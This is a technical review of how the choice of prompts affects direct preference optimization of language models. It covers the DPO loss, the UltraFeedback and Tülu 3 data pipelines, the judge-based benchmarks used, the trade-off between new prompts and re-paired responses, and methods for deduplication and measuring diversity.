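# How the choice of prompts affects direct preference optimization of language models

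## How prompts enter direct preference training

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons between responses. Each training example consists of a prompt, which is the user's message or the conversation so far, and two responses to it, one of which a person or another model has marked as better. Training makes the better response more probable relative to the worse one. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proposed the method as a simpler replacement for reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers first train a reward model to score how good a response is, then train the language model to write responses that score well. DPO needs neither a separate reward model nor new responses generated during training.

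Researchers have since published many variants of the DPO formula. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) judges that the choice of variant matters far less than the starting model and the data. That data includes prompts, which the DPO formula treats quite differently from responses.

### Where DPO comes in a model's training

A language model is first pretrained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text. The pretrained model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Lambert gives the example of Meta's pretrained Llama 3.1 405B. When prompted to complete a sentence about who was US president in 2006, it names George W. Bush and then continues with stray facts about Florida, gambling law and the calendar.

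Post-training turns such a model into an assistant, commonly in three stages. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate example responses. Preference tuning, which includes DPO, trains it on comparisons between responses. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards then has the model attempt problems whose answers a program can check, such as math problems, and reinforces the correct attempts.

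Much of the evidence about prompts comes from two open recipes that follow this order. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of models that the Allen Institute for AI built by post-training Llama 3.1. The institute released the models with their data, code and intermediate versions. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a later family from the same institute, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, which it trained from scratch and released with the data and checkpoints from every stage.

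DPO remains in use although it is not the strongest method. Lambert notes that several comparisons put reinforcement learning slightly ahead, and reasoning models are drawing investment back to it. But *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues, 2026) points out that DPO needs less computation, works well where no program can check the answer, and provides a better starting point for the final stage than SFT alone.

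### The loss and its gradient

A preference dataset is a collection of triples $(x, y_c, y_r)$: a prompt $x$, a chosen response $y_c$ and a rejected response $y_r$. DPO compares two models on each triple. One is the model in training, $\pi_\theta$. The other is the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the starting point and usually the SFT model. For each response, the log-ratio $\ell(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ measures how far training has moved its probability: zero means no change, a positive number means the response has become more probable. The difference between the two log-ratios, times a constant $\beta$, gives a margin:

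$$m = \beta \, [\ell(y_c) - \ell(y_r)]$$

Training minimizes the loss, which is the average of $-\log \sigma(m)$ over the dataset. The logistic function $\sigma(m) = 1/(1+e^{-m})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A larger margin $m$ in favour of the chosen response gives a smaller loss. The constant $\beta$ controls how strongly the method keeps the model close to the reference.

Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and training has moved the chosen response's log-ratio to +2 and the rejected one's to −3. The chosen response is then about seven times as probable as under the reference model, and the rejected one about a twentieth as probable. The margin is 0.1 × (2 − (−3)) = 0.5. The logistic function of 0.5 is about 0.62, so the loss is −log 0.62, or about 0.47. It has fallen from about 0.69 before the first update, when both log-ratios were zero.

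The gradient gives the direction and size of the next update. For a single triple it is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\beta \, \sigma(-m) \, [\nabla_\theta \ell(y_c) - \nabla_\theta \ell(y_r)]$$

Training steps against the gradient, so the bracketed term raises the chosen response's probability and lowers the rejected one's. The factor $\sigma(-m)$ weights the pair. In the example it is about 0.38, compared with 0.5 at the start of training. If the log-ratios were swapped, the margin would be −0.5 and the weight about 0.62. Pairs that the model ranks wrongly therefore get more weight than pairs it ranks correctly. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weighting the model can degenerate.

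The margin depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios. Values of −1 and −6 therefore give the same margin of 0.5, even though both responses have become less probable. Lambert reports that both probabilities often fall in practice. Lambert and colleagues used length-normalized DPO, a variant that divides each log-ratio by the number of tokens in the response. Of the three objectives they compared on an early version of their model, only this one improved on the starting checkpoint overall.

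### What the prompt contributes

Every term in the DPO loss uses the probability of a response given the prompt. The loss does not include the probability of the prompt itself, so getting better at predicting what users will ask does not lower the loss.

The derivation of the method makes a stronger point. Rafailov and colleagues start from the usual goal of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which is to earn a high reward without straying far from the reference model. They show how to write the reward $r$ in terms of $\ell^*(y)$, the log-ratio between the best model for that goal and the reference model:

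$$r(x, y) = \beta \, [\ell^*(y) + \log Z(x)]$$

$Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response to the prompt, so estimating it takes a great deal of computation. But it depends only on the prompt. In the standard Bradley-Terry model of preferences, the probability that one response beats another depends only on the difference between their rewards, so $Z(x)$ cancels, as does any other term that depends only on the prompt. For example, adding three points to the reward of every response to an easy question would change neither the preferences between those responses nor the best model.

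Prompts can therefore affect DPO only through the comparisons that people or models make between responses to them. The choice of prompts determines which kinds of request those comparisons cover. The loss is an average over the dataset, so if a tenth of the triples concern programming, a tenth of the terms in the loss do too. Every update changes parameters that the model also uses for other prompts, so training on one request can affect responses to others, but the size of that effect has to be measured experimentally.

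Prompts also shape the responses. The same model makes different mistakes and shows different habits of style when asked for a proof than when asked for a poem. Curci and colleagues give the example of formatting in mathematical responses, such as a box around the final answer. Two models may differ sharply in such a habit on one type of prompt and hardly at all on another, or they may differ in opposite directions, so an average over the whole dataset hides the pattern.

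Finally, some prompts make it easier to tell which response is better. If two models both name the capital of Australia correctly, a judge has little left to compare except style. Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) tested a related idea in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*. They had GPT-4 Turbo score user prompts from 0 to 7, with one point for each of seven qualities, including specificity, complexity and the need for domain knowledge. They sampled 50 prompts at each score and had a language model compare the responses of a stronger and a weaker model. Across three pairs of models, the stronger model's lead became clearer as the prompt score rose. This supports the idea that prompts affect how clearly a judge can rank responses, but it doesn't show that higher-scoring prompts make better training data, because the experiment involved no training and the score mixes difficulty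 with precise wording.

With these routes, changing the prompts normally also changes the responses, their rankings, and the contrast between chosen and rejected responses. This makes it hard for researchers to isolate the effect of the prompts.

### From a list of prompts to preference pairs

Much of the work on prompts uses a three-stage pipeline: select prompts, sample several responses to each from a pool of models, then rate the responses and form pairs. *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) established this pipeline with a dataset of the same name.

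UltraFeedback draws 63,967 prompts from six public datasets. ShareGPT, a collection of conversations with chatbots, supplied 20,000, and the instruction datasets Evol-Instruct and UltraChat supplied 10,000 each. The rest came from FLAN, a collection of language tasks, and from TruthfulQA and FalseQA, two sets of questions that test truthfulness. Most parts of FLAN contributed ten prompts per task.

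For the second stage, the researchers assembled 17 models, from GPT-4 down to much weaker open models, and drew four at random for each prompt. They deliberately included different sizes of the same model series so that similar styles would appear in both good and bad responses. If one series had always been the best in the pool, its style alone would have become a sign of quality. They also added a short principle to the instructions for each response to vary the models' behaviour further.

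GPT-4 then acted as an LLM judge, a language model that rates or compares responses. It scored each response from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, and gave a written reason for each score. It received all four responses to a prompt together, which was meant to keep its scoring consistent. Four responses form up to six pairs per prompt, and the dataset contains 340,025 pairs across 63,967 prompts.

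Lambert and colleagues kept and expanded this structure for Tülu 3. Their prompts included some already used in SFT, unused ones from the same source datasets, and others from elsewhere. The last group included UltraFeedback's prompts, minus the TruthfulQA questions, since TruthfulQA is also a benchmark. The pool of models generating responses grew to 22, and for some prompts one of the responses came from the Tülu 3 SFT model. Researchers call responses from the model being trained on-policy and responses from other models or people off-policy.

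GPT-4o gave each response four ratings, which were averaged. The response with the highest mean became the chosen response, and the rejected response was drawn at random from the others. If four responses had means of 4.5, 4.0, 3.25 and 2.0, for example, the pair could be anywhere from 0.5 to 2.5 points apart. The choice of judge made little difference. Models trained on ratings from five different judges for the same 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts averaged between 56.6 and 57.3 across the benchmarks. The final mixtures contained 271,409 pairs for the 8-billion-parameter model and 334,302 for the 70-billion-parameter model.

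For the reasoning models in Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues dropped the pool and the judge. A large model, Qwen 3 32B, wrote every chosen response, and a tiny one, Qwen 3 0.6B, wrote every rejected response. When Curci and colleagues tried this shortcut on models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, it did worse than a judged pool. The Olmo 3 models without explicit reasoning were trained on a mixture of pairs made this way and judged pairs. The prompts changed less than the responses did. Most came from the SFT data, and 32,778 of the 200,000 prompts for the reasoning models came from UltraFeedback. A fair amount of what researchers know about prompts in DPO therefore depends on UltraFeedback, which dates from 2023, and datasets derived from it.

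### The benchmarks behind the results

Four benchmarks recur in these experiments. Three of them use a language model to judge responses. Their developers check these three benchmarks against Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare responses from two anonymous models.

AlpacaEval 2 consists of 805 fairly simple instructions. GPT-4 Turbo compares each response with one from a baseline model, also GPT-4 Turbo, and the score is the share of comparisons that the tested model wins. The judge favours long responses. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, found that the baseline model's score ranged from 22.9% to 64.3% depending on whether they asked it to be concise or detailed. Their correction fits a logistic regression that predicts the judge's preference from which model wrote the response, the difference in length, and the difficulty of the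 instruction. Setting the length term to zero then gives an estimate of the win rate at equal length. This narrowed the range to between 41.9% and 51.6%. Corrected results are usually labelled "LC".

Arena-Hard uses the quality scores described above. Li and colleagues began with 200,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, sorted them into topics, discarded prompts that scored below 6 and topics that averaged below 5, and sampled 500 of the remaining prompts. A judge compares each response with a strong baseline's response twice, with the order reversed the second time. The benchmark measures performance on demanding, mostly technical requests. *WildBench* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2024) reports that over 57% of the benchmark is coding and debugging.

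WildBench, their alternative, has 1,024 tasks from WildChat, a collection of a million real conversations with chatbots, in a similar mix to the original conversations. The researchers removed any candidate task that three models all rated easy. Each task comes with a checklist of five to ten questions to guide the judge, such as whether an essay reaches the length that the user requested. WB-Score is a grade from 1 to 10 for each response by itself, while WB-Reward is based on comparisons with responses from three baseline models of different strength. Each of the three teams reports that its own benchmark agrees best with Chatbot Arena, but they used different sets of models and partly different measures of correlation, so we can't tell from these claims which one to trust.

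*Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduces IFEval, a set of 541 prompts built around 25 types of instruction that a program can check without a judge, such as a word limit, a forbidden word or an answer entirely in lowercase. The strict score is based on the response as written, while the loose score also counts responses that pass once formatting marks or an opening or closing line are removed. IFEval measures only whether a response follows explicit constraints, not whether it is otherwise good.

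Whether DPO appears to work can depend on the benchmark. In the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3.1 Instruct model, Ettinger and colleagues saw the length-controlled AlpacaEval score rise from 42.2 after SFT to 69.7 after DPO, while IFEval slipped from 87.7 to 87.3. When training prompts resemble a benchmark's prompts, a gain on that benchmark is weaker evidence of general improvement than a gain elsewhere. Lin and colleagues kept their WildBench test tasks out of the public WildChat data, but a model trained on other WildChat prompts is still trained on the kind of request that WildBench contains. Lambert and colleagues built some of their training prompts from IFEval's list of constraint types.

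### Five properties of prompts

The experiments vary five properties, including the number of unique prompts and their variety. The number of unique prompts is distinct from the number of preference pairs, as UltraFeedback's two totals show. Variety is a separate property because a large dataset can still consist mostly of near-duplicates, which differ only in surface wording or in the details that fill a template. Even in AlpacaEval, more than 20 of the 805 instructions are requests for recipes.

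Prompts also differ in whether the model already trained on them during SFT and in who wrote them. People write some prompts, in real use or for a dataset, and language models write or rewrite others. Finally, prompts differ in difficulty, which researchers measure in ways that may not agree. Some ask a model to rate the text of the prompt, as WildBench does, and others look at how well a particular model answers it.

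## Adding new prompts versus adding pairs on the same prompts

A developer can enlarge a preference dataset by adding new prompts or by adding pairs on the prompts already in it. A new prompt needs at least two responses and a judgement of which is better. Re-pairing adds pairs on an old prompt with almost no extra work. For example, if models have already written four responses and a judge has scored them, the developer only has to match them up in new combinations. Resampling, in which models write further responses to an old prompt, takes more work because a judge has to rate those responses too.

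### Six pairs from four responses

A prompt with $n$ responses gives $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, so four responses give six. UltraFeedback has four responses to each of its 63,967 prompts, so it could supply 383,802 pairs. The published total is 340,025, perhaps because it leaves out ties. Most DPO users take far fewer. *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) describes the usual version of the dataset, which pairs the top-scoring response with a random one of the other three, as Tülu 3 does. That gives about 64,000 pairs and leaves half of the responses unused.

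Six times as much data for no extra labelling sounds like a bargain, but the six pairs overlap heavily. Number the responses from best to worst, and write $m_{12}$ for the DPO margin between the best and the second-best. Each margin is a difference between two log-ratios, so the longer comparisons are sums of the shorter ones:

$$m_{13} = m_{12} + m_{23}, \qquad m_{24} = m_{23} + m_{34}, \qquad m_{14} = m_{12} + m_{23} + m_{34}$$

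Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and the four log-ratios are +2, +1, 0 and −3. The margins between neighbours are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.3. The other three margins are sums of these, so they must be 0.2, 0.4 and 0.5. In general, $n$ responses have only $n-1$ independent margins, however many pairs a developer forms.

The six pairs formed from four ranked responses to the same prompt also overlap in their gradients. Before the first update, every margin is zero, so every pair has the same weight. Training pushes the best response up three times, the second-best up twice and down once, the third-best up once and down twice, and the worst down three times. The net pushes, from best to worst, are +3, +1, −1 and −3. A developer could get the same first update from fewer pairs with suitable weights.

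The extra pairs still have some value. A single pair of best against worst contains no information about the two responses in between. Extra pairs can also help when labels are noisy. Suppose a judge compares each pair separately and estimates how much better one response is, with independent errors of equal variance. Comparing responses A and B directly gives one estimate of their difference. Comparing each of them with C gives a second estimate, and comparing each with D gives a third, both with twice the variance of the first. The best weighted average of the three has half the variance of the direct estimate.

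UltraFeedback's labels lack this advantage. GPT-4 scored each response, and the six comparisons come from subtracting those scores. If GPT-4 overrated one response, the same error affects all three pairs that contain it.

### The two experiments in Tülu 3

Lambert and colleagues tried both adding new prompts and adding pairs on the same prompts. In one experiment, they trained on increasingly large samples of a fixed preference mixture, from 5% of its unique prompts to all of them. Scores rose on several benchmarks as the number of prompts grew.

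The other experiment kept UltraFeedback's prompts and re-paired the four existing responses to each, increasing the number of pairs from 64,000 to 180,000 and then 383,000. The average score stayed flat, and scores fell slightly on AlpacaEval, GSM8K (school math word problems) and DROP (a reading test that involves some arithmetic). This result is more striking because the larger datasets contained responses that the smallest one lacked. One pair per prompt uses about 128,000 responses, while all six pairs use about 256,000.

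In both experiments, the team trained for a single pass over the data, so a larger dataset also meant more updates. The gain from new prompts might therefore come partly from longer training. The re-pairing result is evidence against this, because the model did not improve even with about six times as many updates. But the two experiments used different prompt pools, so one is only a rough control for the other.

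Re-pairing also changes the kind of pair the model trains on. Under the usual rule, the chosen response is always the best of four. With all six pairs, it is the best in only three, and in the rest training favors the second- or third-best response. The average gap between the chosen and rejected responses also shrinks, from two ranks when the rejected response is picked at random from the lower three to about 1.7 across all six pairs. A version with 383,000 pairs also cannot leave out ties, so some of its labels may be arbitrary. The average may have stayed flat because the extra pairs carried little information, or because they carried some and the weaker pairs cancelled it out, and the experiment does not show which.

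Resampling did no better in a test on another family of models. In *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), the technical report on the Ling models, the team expanded a DPO dataset by repeating prompts with new responses, which they sampled at different temperatures (a setting that controls how random a model's output is). Performance fell slightly compared with the original dataset. The report concludes that developers should prioritize diverse, unique prompts. The experiment doesn't fully support this conclusion, because it compared adding repeated prompts with adding no data, not with adding the same number of new prompts. The report also gives no dataset sizes or scores for this test.

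A second training example on the same prompt can help when it adds information that the first one lacked. *Reward-Augmented Data Enhances Direct Preference Alignment of LLMs* (2024) turns each pair into two by adding a target score to the prompt. The pair keeps its order when the target is the chosen response's score and flips when the target is the rejected response's score, because the rejected response then fits the request better. Applying this to half of UltraFeedback produced a dataset as large as the original with half the prompts. DPO on this dataset beat DPO on the full original by a wide margin and did nearly as well as DPO with every prompt augmented. It is debatable whether prompts with different targets still count as the same prompt. But the added examples do carry information about the size of the scores, which ordinary DPO uses only to determine which response is preferred.

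### A result in favour of more responses

Song, Yu and colleagues (2024) reached a seemingly opposite conclusion in *Scaling Data Diversity for Fine-Tuning Language Models in Human Alignment*. They asked how to divide a fixed annotation budget between prompts and responses, counting each ranked response as one annotation. A budget of 48,000 annotations therefore covers 24,000 prompts with two responses each, 16,000 with three or 12,000 with four. They repeated the comparison with a budget of 6,000.

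Their data came from HH-RLHF, a collection of conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness in which people had compared two responses to each prompt. The extra responses came from two older models, Curie and Alpaca. No person had ranked these, so the researchers used a reward model to rank all the responses, including the two that people had compared. They evaluated the trained models with a second, larger reward model.

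They used two training methods instead of DPO. The first was SFT on the top-ranked response alone. The second was Preference Ranking Optimization (PRO), which contrasts the best response with all those below it, then the second-best with all those below it, and so on down the ranking. PRO also uses the gaps between reward scores, adds an SFT term for the best response, and has no reference model.

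The table gives the average reward scores for the larger budget. The column of possible pairs shows how many comparisons each ranking implies.

| Prompts | Responses per prompt | Possible pairs | OPT-1.3B, PRO | OPT-1.3B, SFT | LLaMA-7B, PRO | LLaMA-7B, SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24,000 | 2 | 24,000 | 53.78 | 52.63 | 55.16 | 54.63 |
| 16,000 | 3 | 48,000 | 54.67 | 54.18 | 55.89 | 55.53 |
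| 12,000 | 4 | 72,000 | 55.30 | 55.06 | 57.50 | 56.13 |

Four responses on half the prompts beat two responses on all of them in every setting, at both budgets. Three responses did not always beat two, and did marginally worse with LLaMA-7B at the smaller budget under both methods. Each LLaMA result comes from a single training run, so small differences between them are weak evidence.

New prompts also helped. With two responses per prompt, going from 3,000 to 24,000 prompts raised the PRO score of OPT-1.3B from 50.13 to 53.78. This agrees with Tülu 3 that more prompts are useful. The disagreement is over whether more pairs on the same prompts are useful too, and how the two compare at equal cost.

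The two options take equal annotation work only if the annotator scores each response separately. If people compare responses two at a time, 24,000 prompts with two responses take 24,000 comparisons. Sorting four responses can take five comparisons, so 12,000 such prompts may need up to 60,000. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) counts annotation work in comparisons, in a simulation of how to build test sets for reward models. For the same number of comparisons, more responses per prompt made the tests more informative about how well a reward model picks the best of several samples, though the benefit shrank quickly. They brought no significant advantage in predicting the results of reinforcement learning. The simulation didn't directly test training data, but it shows that how annotation work is counted can decide whether more prompts or more responses per prompt looks better.

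### Can the two results both be right?

Going from two responses to four added 1.5 to 2.3 points under PRO, which learns from the whole ranking at once. On the same test data, it added 1.3 to 2.4 points under SFT, which learns from no comparisons, so PRO's training algorithm may not explain its gain. SFT's gain must have come through the top-ranked response, because SFT trained the model on that response alone.

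This may be because, as Song and colleagues also mention, the best response is likely to be better when there are more to choose from. If response quality followed a normal distribution, the best of two would be on average 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of four 1.03. In the UltraFeedback experiment, even the smallest dataset had this benefit because the usual pairing rule picks the best of four responses, so re-pairing could not improve on it.

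That is probably the main reason for the conflict. Song and colleagues added new responses from different models, often including a better top response, while Lambert and colleagues rearranged responses they already had. The Ling test fits this explanation less well, because it added new responses and the result was still a small decline. Sampling at another temperature may produce less variety than sampling from another model, but the report has no measurements that would settle this.

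The algorithm could still matter, because both methods in Song and colleagues' study train the model to imitate the best response, and DPO does not. DPO may gain less from an improvement in the chosen response if the rejected response improves too.

Scale looks like a weaker explanation. The advantage of four responses over two appeared with models of 1.3 and 7 billion parameters and at both budgets, and did not shrink consistently as the budget grew. For OPT-1.3B, it fell from 2.2 to 1.5 points under PRO but rose from 1.5 to 2.4 under SFT. Still, the larger budget covered 24,000 prompts, while Lambert and colleagues started with 64,000. They also used a capable SFT model, which had less to learn from a good example response.

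The metric probably exaggerates the gain. One reward model ranked the training responses and another, from the same OpenAssistant project, scored the results. If both favor some style, giving the first more responses to choose from will raise the second's scores whether or not the results are better. The test prompts also came from HH-RLHF, which leaves out most of the math and reading skills that Tülu 3's benchmarks cover. But Song and colleagues also had GPT-4 compare the outputs of the LLaMA-7B models, and its judgments matched the reward model's ranking. Scores on AlpacaEval, the Tülu 3 benchmark most similar to the GPT-4 comparison, still fell after re-pairing, so different metrics can't explain the whole conflict.

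*Annotation-Efficient Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (Jinnai and Honda, 2024) tests how to spend an annotation budget with DPO itself. Jinnai and Honda had models generate several responses to each prompt, selected a small subset that was both good and diverse, and paid for labels only on that subset. This beat standard DPO with the same number of annotations. The result supports a middle position, that generating more responses per prompt can improve DPO but labelling every comparison among them is a poor use of money. Nobody seems to have run DPO on the three allocations that Song and colleagues compared, which would be the most direct test.

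### When more prompts stop helping

In announcing Tülu 3, Lambert and colleagues described UltraFeedback's roughly 60,000 samples as too narrow a base for open DPO research. Tülu 3's preference data had over 300,000 prompts, about 30% as many as its SFT data. They predicted that preference datasets would eventually have about as many prompts as SFT datasets.

By contrast, the mixture for Olmo 3's models without explicit reasoning has 259,922 prompts for DPO and about 2.15 million for SFT, a ratio of 12%. The Olmo 3 team had found that DPO does not improve steadily with more data. When they trained on increasing numbers of their pairs of large-model and tiny-model responses, scores on AlpacaEval and on ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, rose until about 75,000 to 100,000 pairs. After that, more data either had no effect or lowered scores. Scores on problems from the 2024 AIME, a high-school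 math competition, had not yet levelled off when the other two began to drop. First experiments with pairs from a GPT judge showed similar trends.

The team trained for one pass, so the size of the dataset also set the number of updates, and the peak therefore does not establish a limit on how many prompts are useful. They interpret the decline as a reason to stop training early, and they tuned dataset size together with the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the model. A run with 200,000 prompts and smaller updates might peak later. To separate the effect of more prompts from the effect of more updates, an experiment would have to hold the number of updates constant and vary only how many of the prompts are unique.

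The finding qualifies the Tülu 3 result, in which performance was still improving when every prompt in the mixture had been used. The two teams used different base models and different kinds of pair, and a model may learn to prefer a large model's responses over a tiny one's more quickly than it learns a judge's finer distinctions. Still, a developer can't assume from past gains that adding another 100,000 prompts will help.

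Some prompts may also contribute almost nothing. Guo, Li and colleagues (2025) measured how much a model's preferences vary across pairs of responses to the same prompt in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*. If all the responses to a prompt look about equally good, the model is close to indifferent on every pair and the variance is near zero. They proved that this variance puts an upper limit on the size of a prompt's DPO gradient, so low-variance prompts can only produce small updates. Training on the 10% of UltraFeedback's prompts with the highest variance, about 6,400, gave better results than training on all of them. This is consistent with the gain from more prompts in Tülu 3, where the smaller samples were not selected for quality, but it means that the number of unique prompts is a poor measure of how much a model can learn from a dataset.

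### Finding and removing near-duplicates

Near-duplicates make the number of prompts even less informative. Song and colleagues suspect that they are one reason returns diminish as datasets grow, and propose a diversity formula that discounts repeated phrases. It is more common to remove the repeats through deduplication. Developers usually start with the method that takes the least compute, then use ones that take more.

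**Exact matching after normalization** means stripping out differences that should not matter, then deleting all but one copy of each identical text. Zhou and Li (2026) did this in *RMGAP* while building a benchmark for reward models. They converted prompts to lower case, removed spaces at the ends and every character that was not a letter or a digit, and compared the results. This removed 712 of the 4,275 prompts that had passed their earlier filters, or about one in six.

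The method is fast and easy to check, but it misses repeats that differ by even one word. For example, it keeps both "Write a poem about autumn" and "Write me a poem about autumn". It can also merge prompts that differ in an important way. "What is 5+3?" and "What is 5-3?" become identical when punctuation and symbols are removed. The risk is particularly high for code, where a bracket or an operator can change the whole task. A milder normalization that only evens out spaces and capitals avoids most of these errors but catches fewer repeats.

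**Matching shared templates.** Automated users send thousands of prompts that consist of one fixed text with a few details filled in, so there may be no exact duplicates among them. To limit such prompts in WildChat, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) grouped prompts by their first 100 characters, ignoring differences in spacing, and kept at most five from each group in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, a study of unexpected behaviour in language models.

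This works when the fixed text comes first. If a template opens with the detail that varies, such as a product name, every prompt ends up in its own group and nothing is removed. The opposite error occurs when a user pastes the same long introduction, such as a paragraph about how the chatbot should behave, before unrelated questions. All but five of those requests would be removed. Keeping five instead of one limits the damage but leaves some repetition in.

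**Matching embeddings.** An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. To compare two prompts, developers usually take the cosine similarity of their embeddings $a$ and $b$:

$$\cos(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert}$$

The similarity is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. After exact matching, Zhou and Li grouped prompts with a similarity of at least 0.70 and kept one from each group. This removed another 192 prompts and left 3,371.

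In a simple version of this procedure, a program goes through the prompts in order and keeps each one only if it is not too similar to any it has already kept. The outcome can depend on that order. Suppose prompt B is close to both A and C, but A and C are not close to each other. If A comes first, the program drops B and keeps A and C. If B comes first, it drops A and C. Large projects also often need approximate search, because comparing every pair of prompts takes a lot of computation, and 64,000 prompts form about two billion pairs.

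Embeddings catch paraphrases that the other methods miss. Their errors usually come from giving high similarity scores to prompts that share a topic but ask for different things. Requests to sort a list in ascending and in descending order may score as near-duplicates, as may two math problems with the same story and different numbers. Conversely, a thousand requests to summarize a pasted article can score as dissimilar, because most of each prompt is the article. The similarity threshold determines which error is more common, and no threshold is right for every embedding model or type of prompt. Zhou and Li also used 0.70 as the minimum similarity for accepting a rewritten prompt as a paraphrase of the original.

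There is no direct evidence that any of this improves DPO, and nobody appears to have published a comparison of DPO with and without deduplication. Zhou and Li were building a benchmark, and Karvonen and colleagues were selecting conversations to investigate. The Ling team came closer when they removed the most similar 10 to 20% of their instruction data, judged by embeddings of both prompts and responses, and saw no harm to the model's core abilities. But that data was for SFT, much of the repetition was in synthetic code, and finding no harm is weaker evidence than finding a gain. The nearest substitutes for a direct comparison are the tests with repeated prompts in Tülu 3 and Ling, but those prompts were identical, whereas near-duplicates at least vary the details.

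Two near-identical prompts can have quite different responses, so deleting one also deletes a comparison that the other does not contain. Deduplication also changes how much each kind of request counts in the loss. If one template supplies 3,200 of 64,000 pairs, cutting them to five reduces that request's share of the loss from 5% to almost nothing. This is welcome if a single bot sent them all, but less clearly so if thousands of people asked for roughly the same thing, because the repetition then reflects what users want from the model. A fair test would replace the deleted prompts with others from the same sources to keep the number of pairs the same, and would check the results on both common and rare requests.

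## Measuring diversity and choosing a varied set of prompts

Deduplication removes repeats, but the remaining prompts can still be requests for much the same kinds of thing. Suppose a developer has 1,000 prompts with no near-duplicates, of which 800 are requests for help with Python, 150 for health advice and 50 for poems. Another set of 1,000 covers a hundred subjects evenly. DPO on the first set would consist mostly of comparisons between answers about Python.

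To choose a varied set of prompts, a developer first needs a way to measure diversity. Researchers have proposed several measures, mostly for SFT data, but two measures can rank the same two datasets in opposite orders.

### Counting topics and intents

One way to measure diversity is to label each prompt with its topics and intents and count the distinct labels. In *#InsTag*, Lu, Yuan and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT tag prompts from public SFT datasets without giving it a fixed list of tags. This produced over 100,000 distinct tags, many of them variants of one another. The researchers dropped every tag that appeared fewer than 20 times, which left 8,541. They then merged tags that differed only in form, had similar meanings, or almost always appeared together, such as "mathematics" and "math problem", which left about 6,600.

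If $T$ is this full list and $T(D)$ is the set of tags that occur in dataset $D$, the diversity of the dataset is the share of the list that it covers:

$$\text{diversity}(D) = \frac{|T(D)|}{|T|}$$

A dataset that contains 1,650 of 6,600 tags therefore scores 25%. Lu and colleagues also measure complexity, which is the average number of tags per prompt. They had GPT-4 check the tags on a sample of 2,000 prompts, and it found no wrong tag on 96.1% of them. GPT-4 also checked another 2,000 cases to see whether a tag kept the same meaning from prompt to prompt, and found that it did in 86.6%.

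Coverage ignores how often each tag occurs. One request for a poem covers poetry as fully as 500 do, so the Python-heavy set could score well. Larger datasets also tend to cover more tags, so the measure is hard to interpret unless the datasets are the same size. The tags are also coarse. *From Tags to Trees* (2026) points out that they capture general intents but are poor at capturing the specific entities, contexts and constraints in a request. For example, requests to plan a weekend in Oslo on a small budget and a week in Rome with a wheelchair user might both be tagged "travel planning".

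### Distances, clusters and entropy

Embeddings can measure diversity without a list of tags. The simplest embedding measure is the average distance between pairs of prompts, where distance is one minus the cosine similarity, but it can miss heavy repetition. For example, suppose a set of 1,000 prompts contains 100 copies each of ten unrelated prompts, and unrelated prompts have a similarity of zero. About 90% of the possible pairs consist of two different prompts, so the average distance is about 0.90, only slightly below the 1.00 that a thousand unrelated prompts would score.

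Entropy takes account of how evenly the prompts are spread. *Measuring Data Diversity for Instruction Tuning* (2025) gives the formula for prompts sorted into $K$ clusters, where $p_k$ is the share of prompts in cluster $k$:

$$H = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \log p_k$$

The exponential of $H$ can be read as an effective number of clusters. For clusters of 800, 150 and 50 prompts, $H$ is about 0.61 and the effective number is 1.85. Three equal clusters would have an effective number of 3. The result depends on how many clusters the developer chooses, and it does not measure variety within a cluster.

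The Vendi score applies the same idea without clusters. It starts from a matrix $K$ that contains the similarity between every two of the $n$ prompts, with ones on the diagonal. The eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of $K/n$ add up to 1, and the score is the exponential of their entropy:

$$\text{VS} = \exp\Big(-\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\Big)$$

The ten prompts copied 100 times score 10, and a thousand unrelated prompts score 1,000, so this measure does detect the repetition. If prompts had a similarity of 1 within a cluster and 0 between clusters, the nonzero eigenvalues would equal each cluster's share of the prompts, and the Python-heavy set would again score 1.85. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2024) note in *Diversity Measurement and Subset Selection for Instruction Tuning Datasets* that the score does not scale well to large datasets.

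They propose another measure, based on the determinant of a similarity matrix $L$. For two prompts with similarity $s$, the determinant is $1 - s^2$, which is 1 for unrelated prompts, 0.19 for a similarity of 0.9 and 0 for exact copies. For a dataset of $N$ examples, the log determinant distance is

$$\text{LDD} = \frac{1}{N} \log \frac{\det R}{\det L}$$

where $R$ is the similarity matrix of a maximally diverse reference set, which they generate as random points on a high-dimensional sphere. A smaller distance means a more diverse dataset. One exact duplicate makes $\det L$ zero and the distance infinite, so deduplication has to come first.

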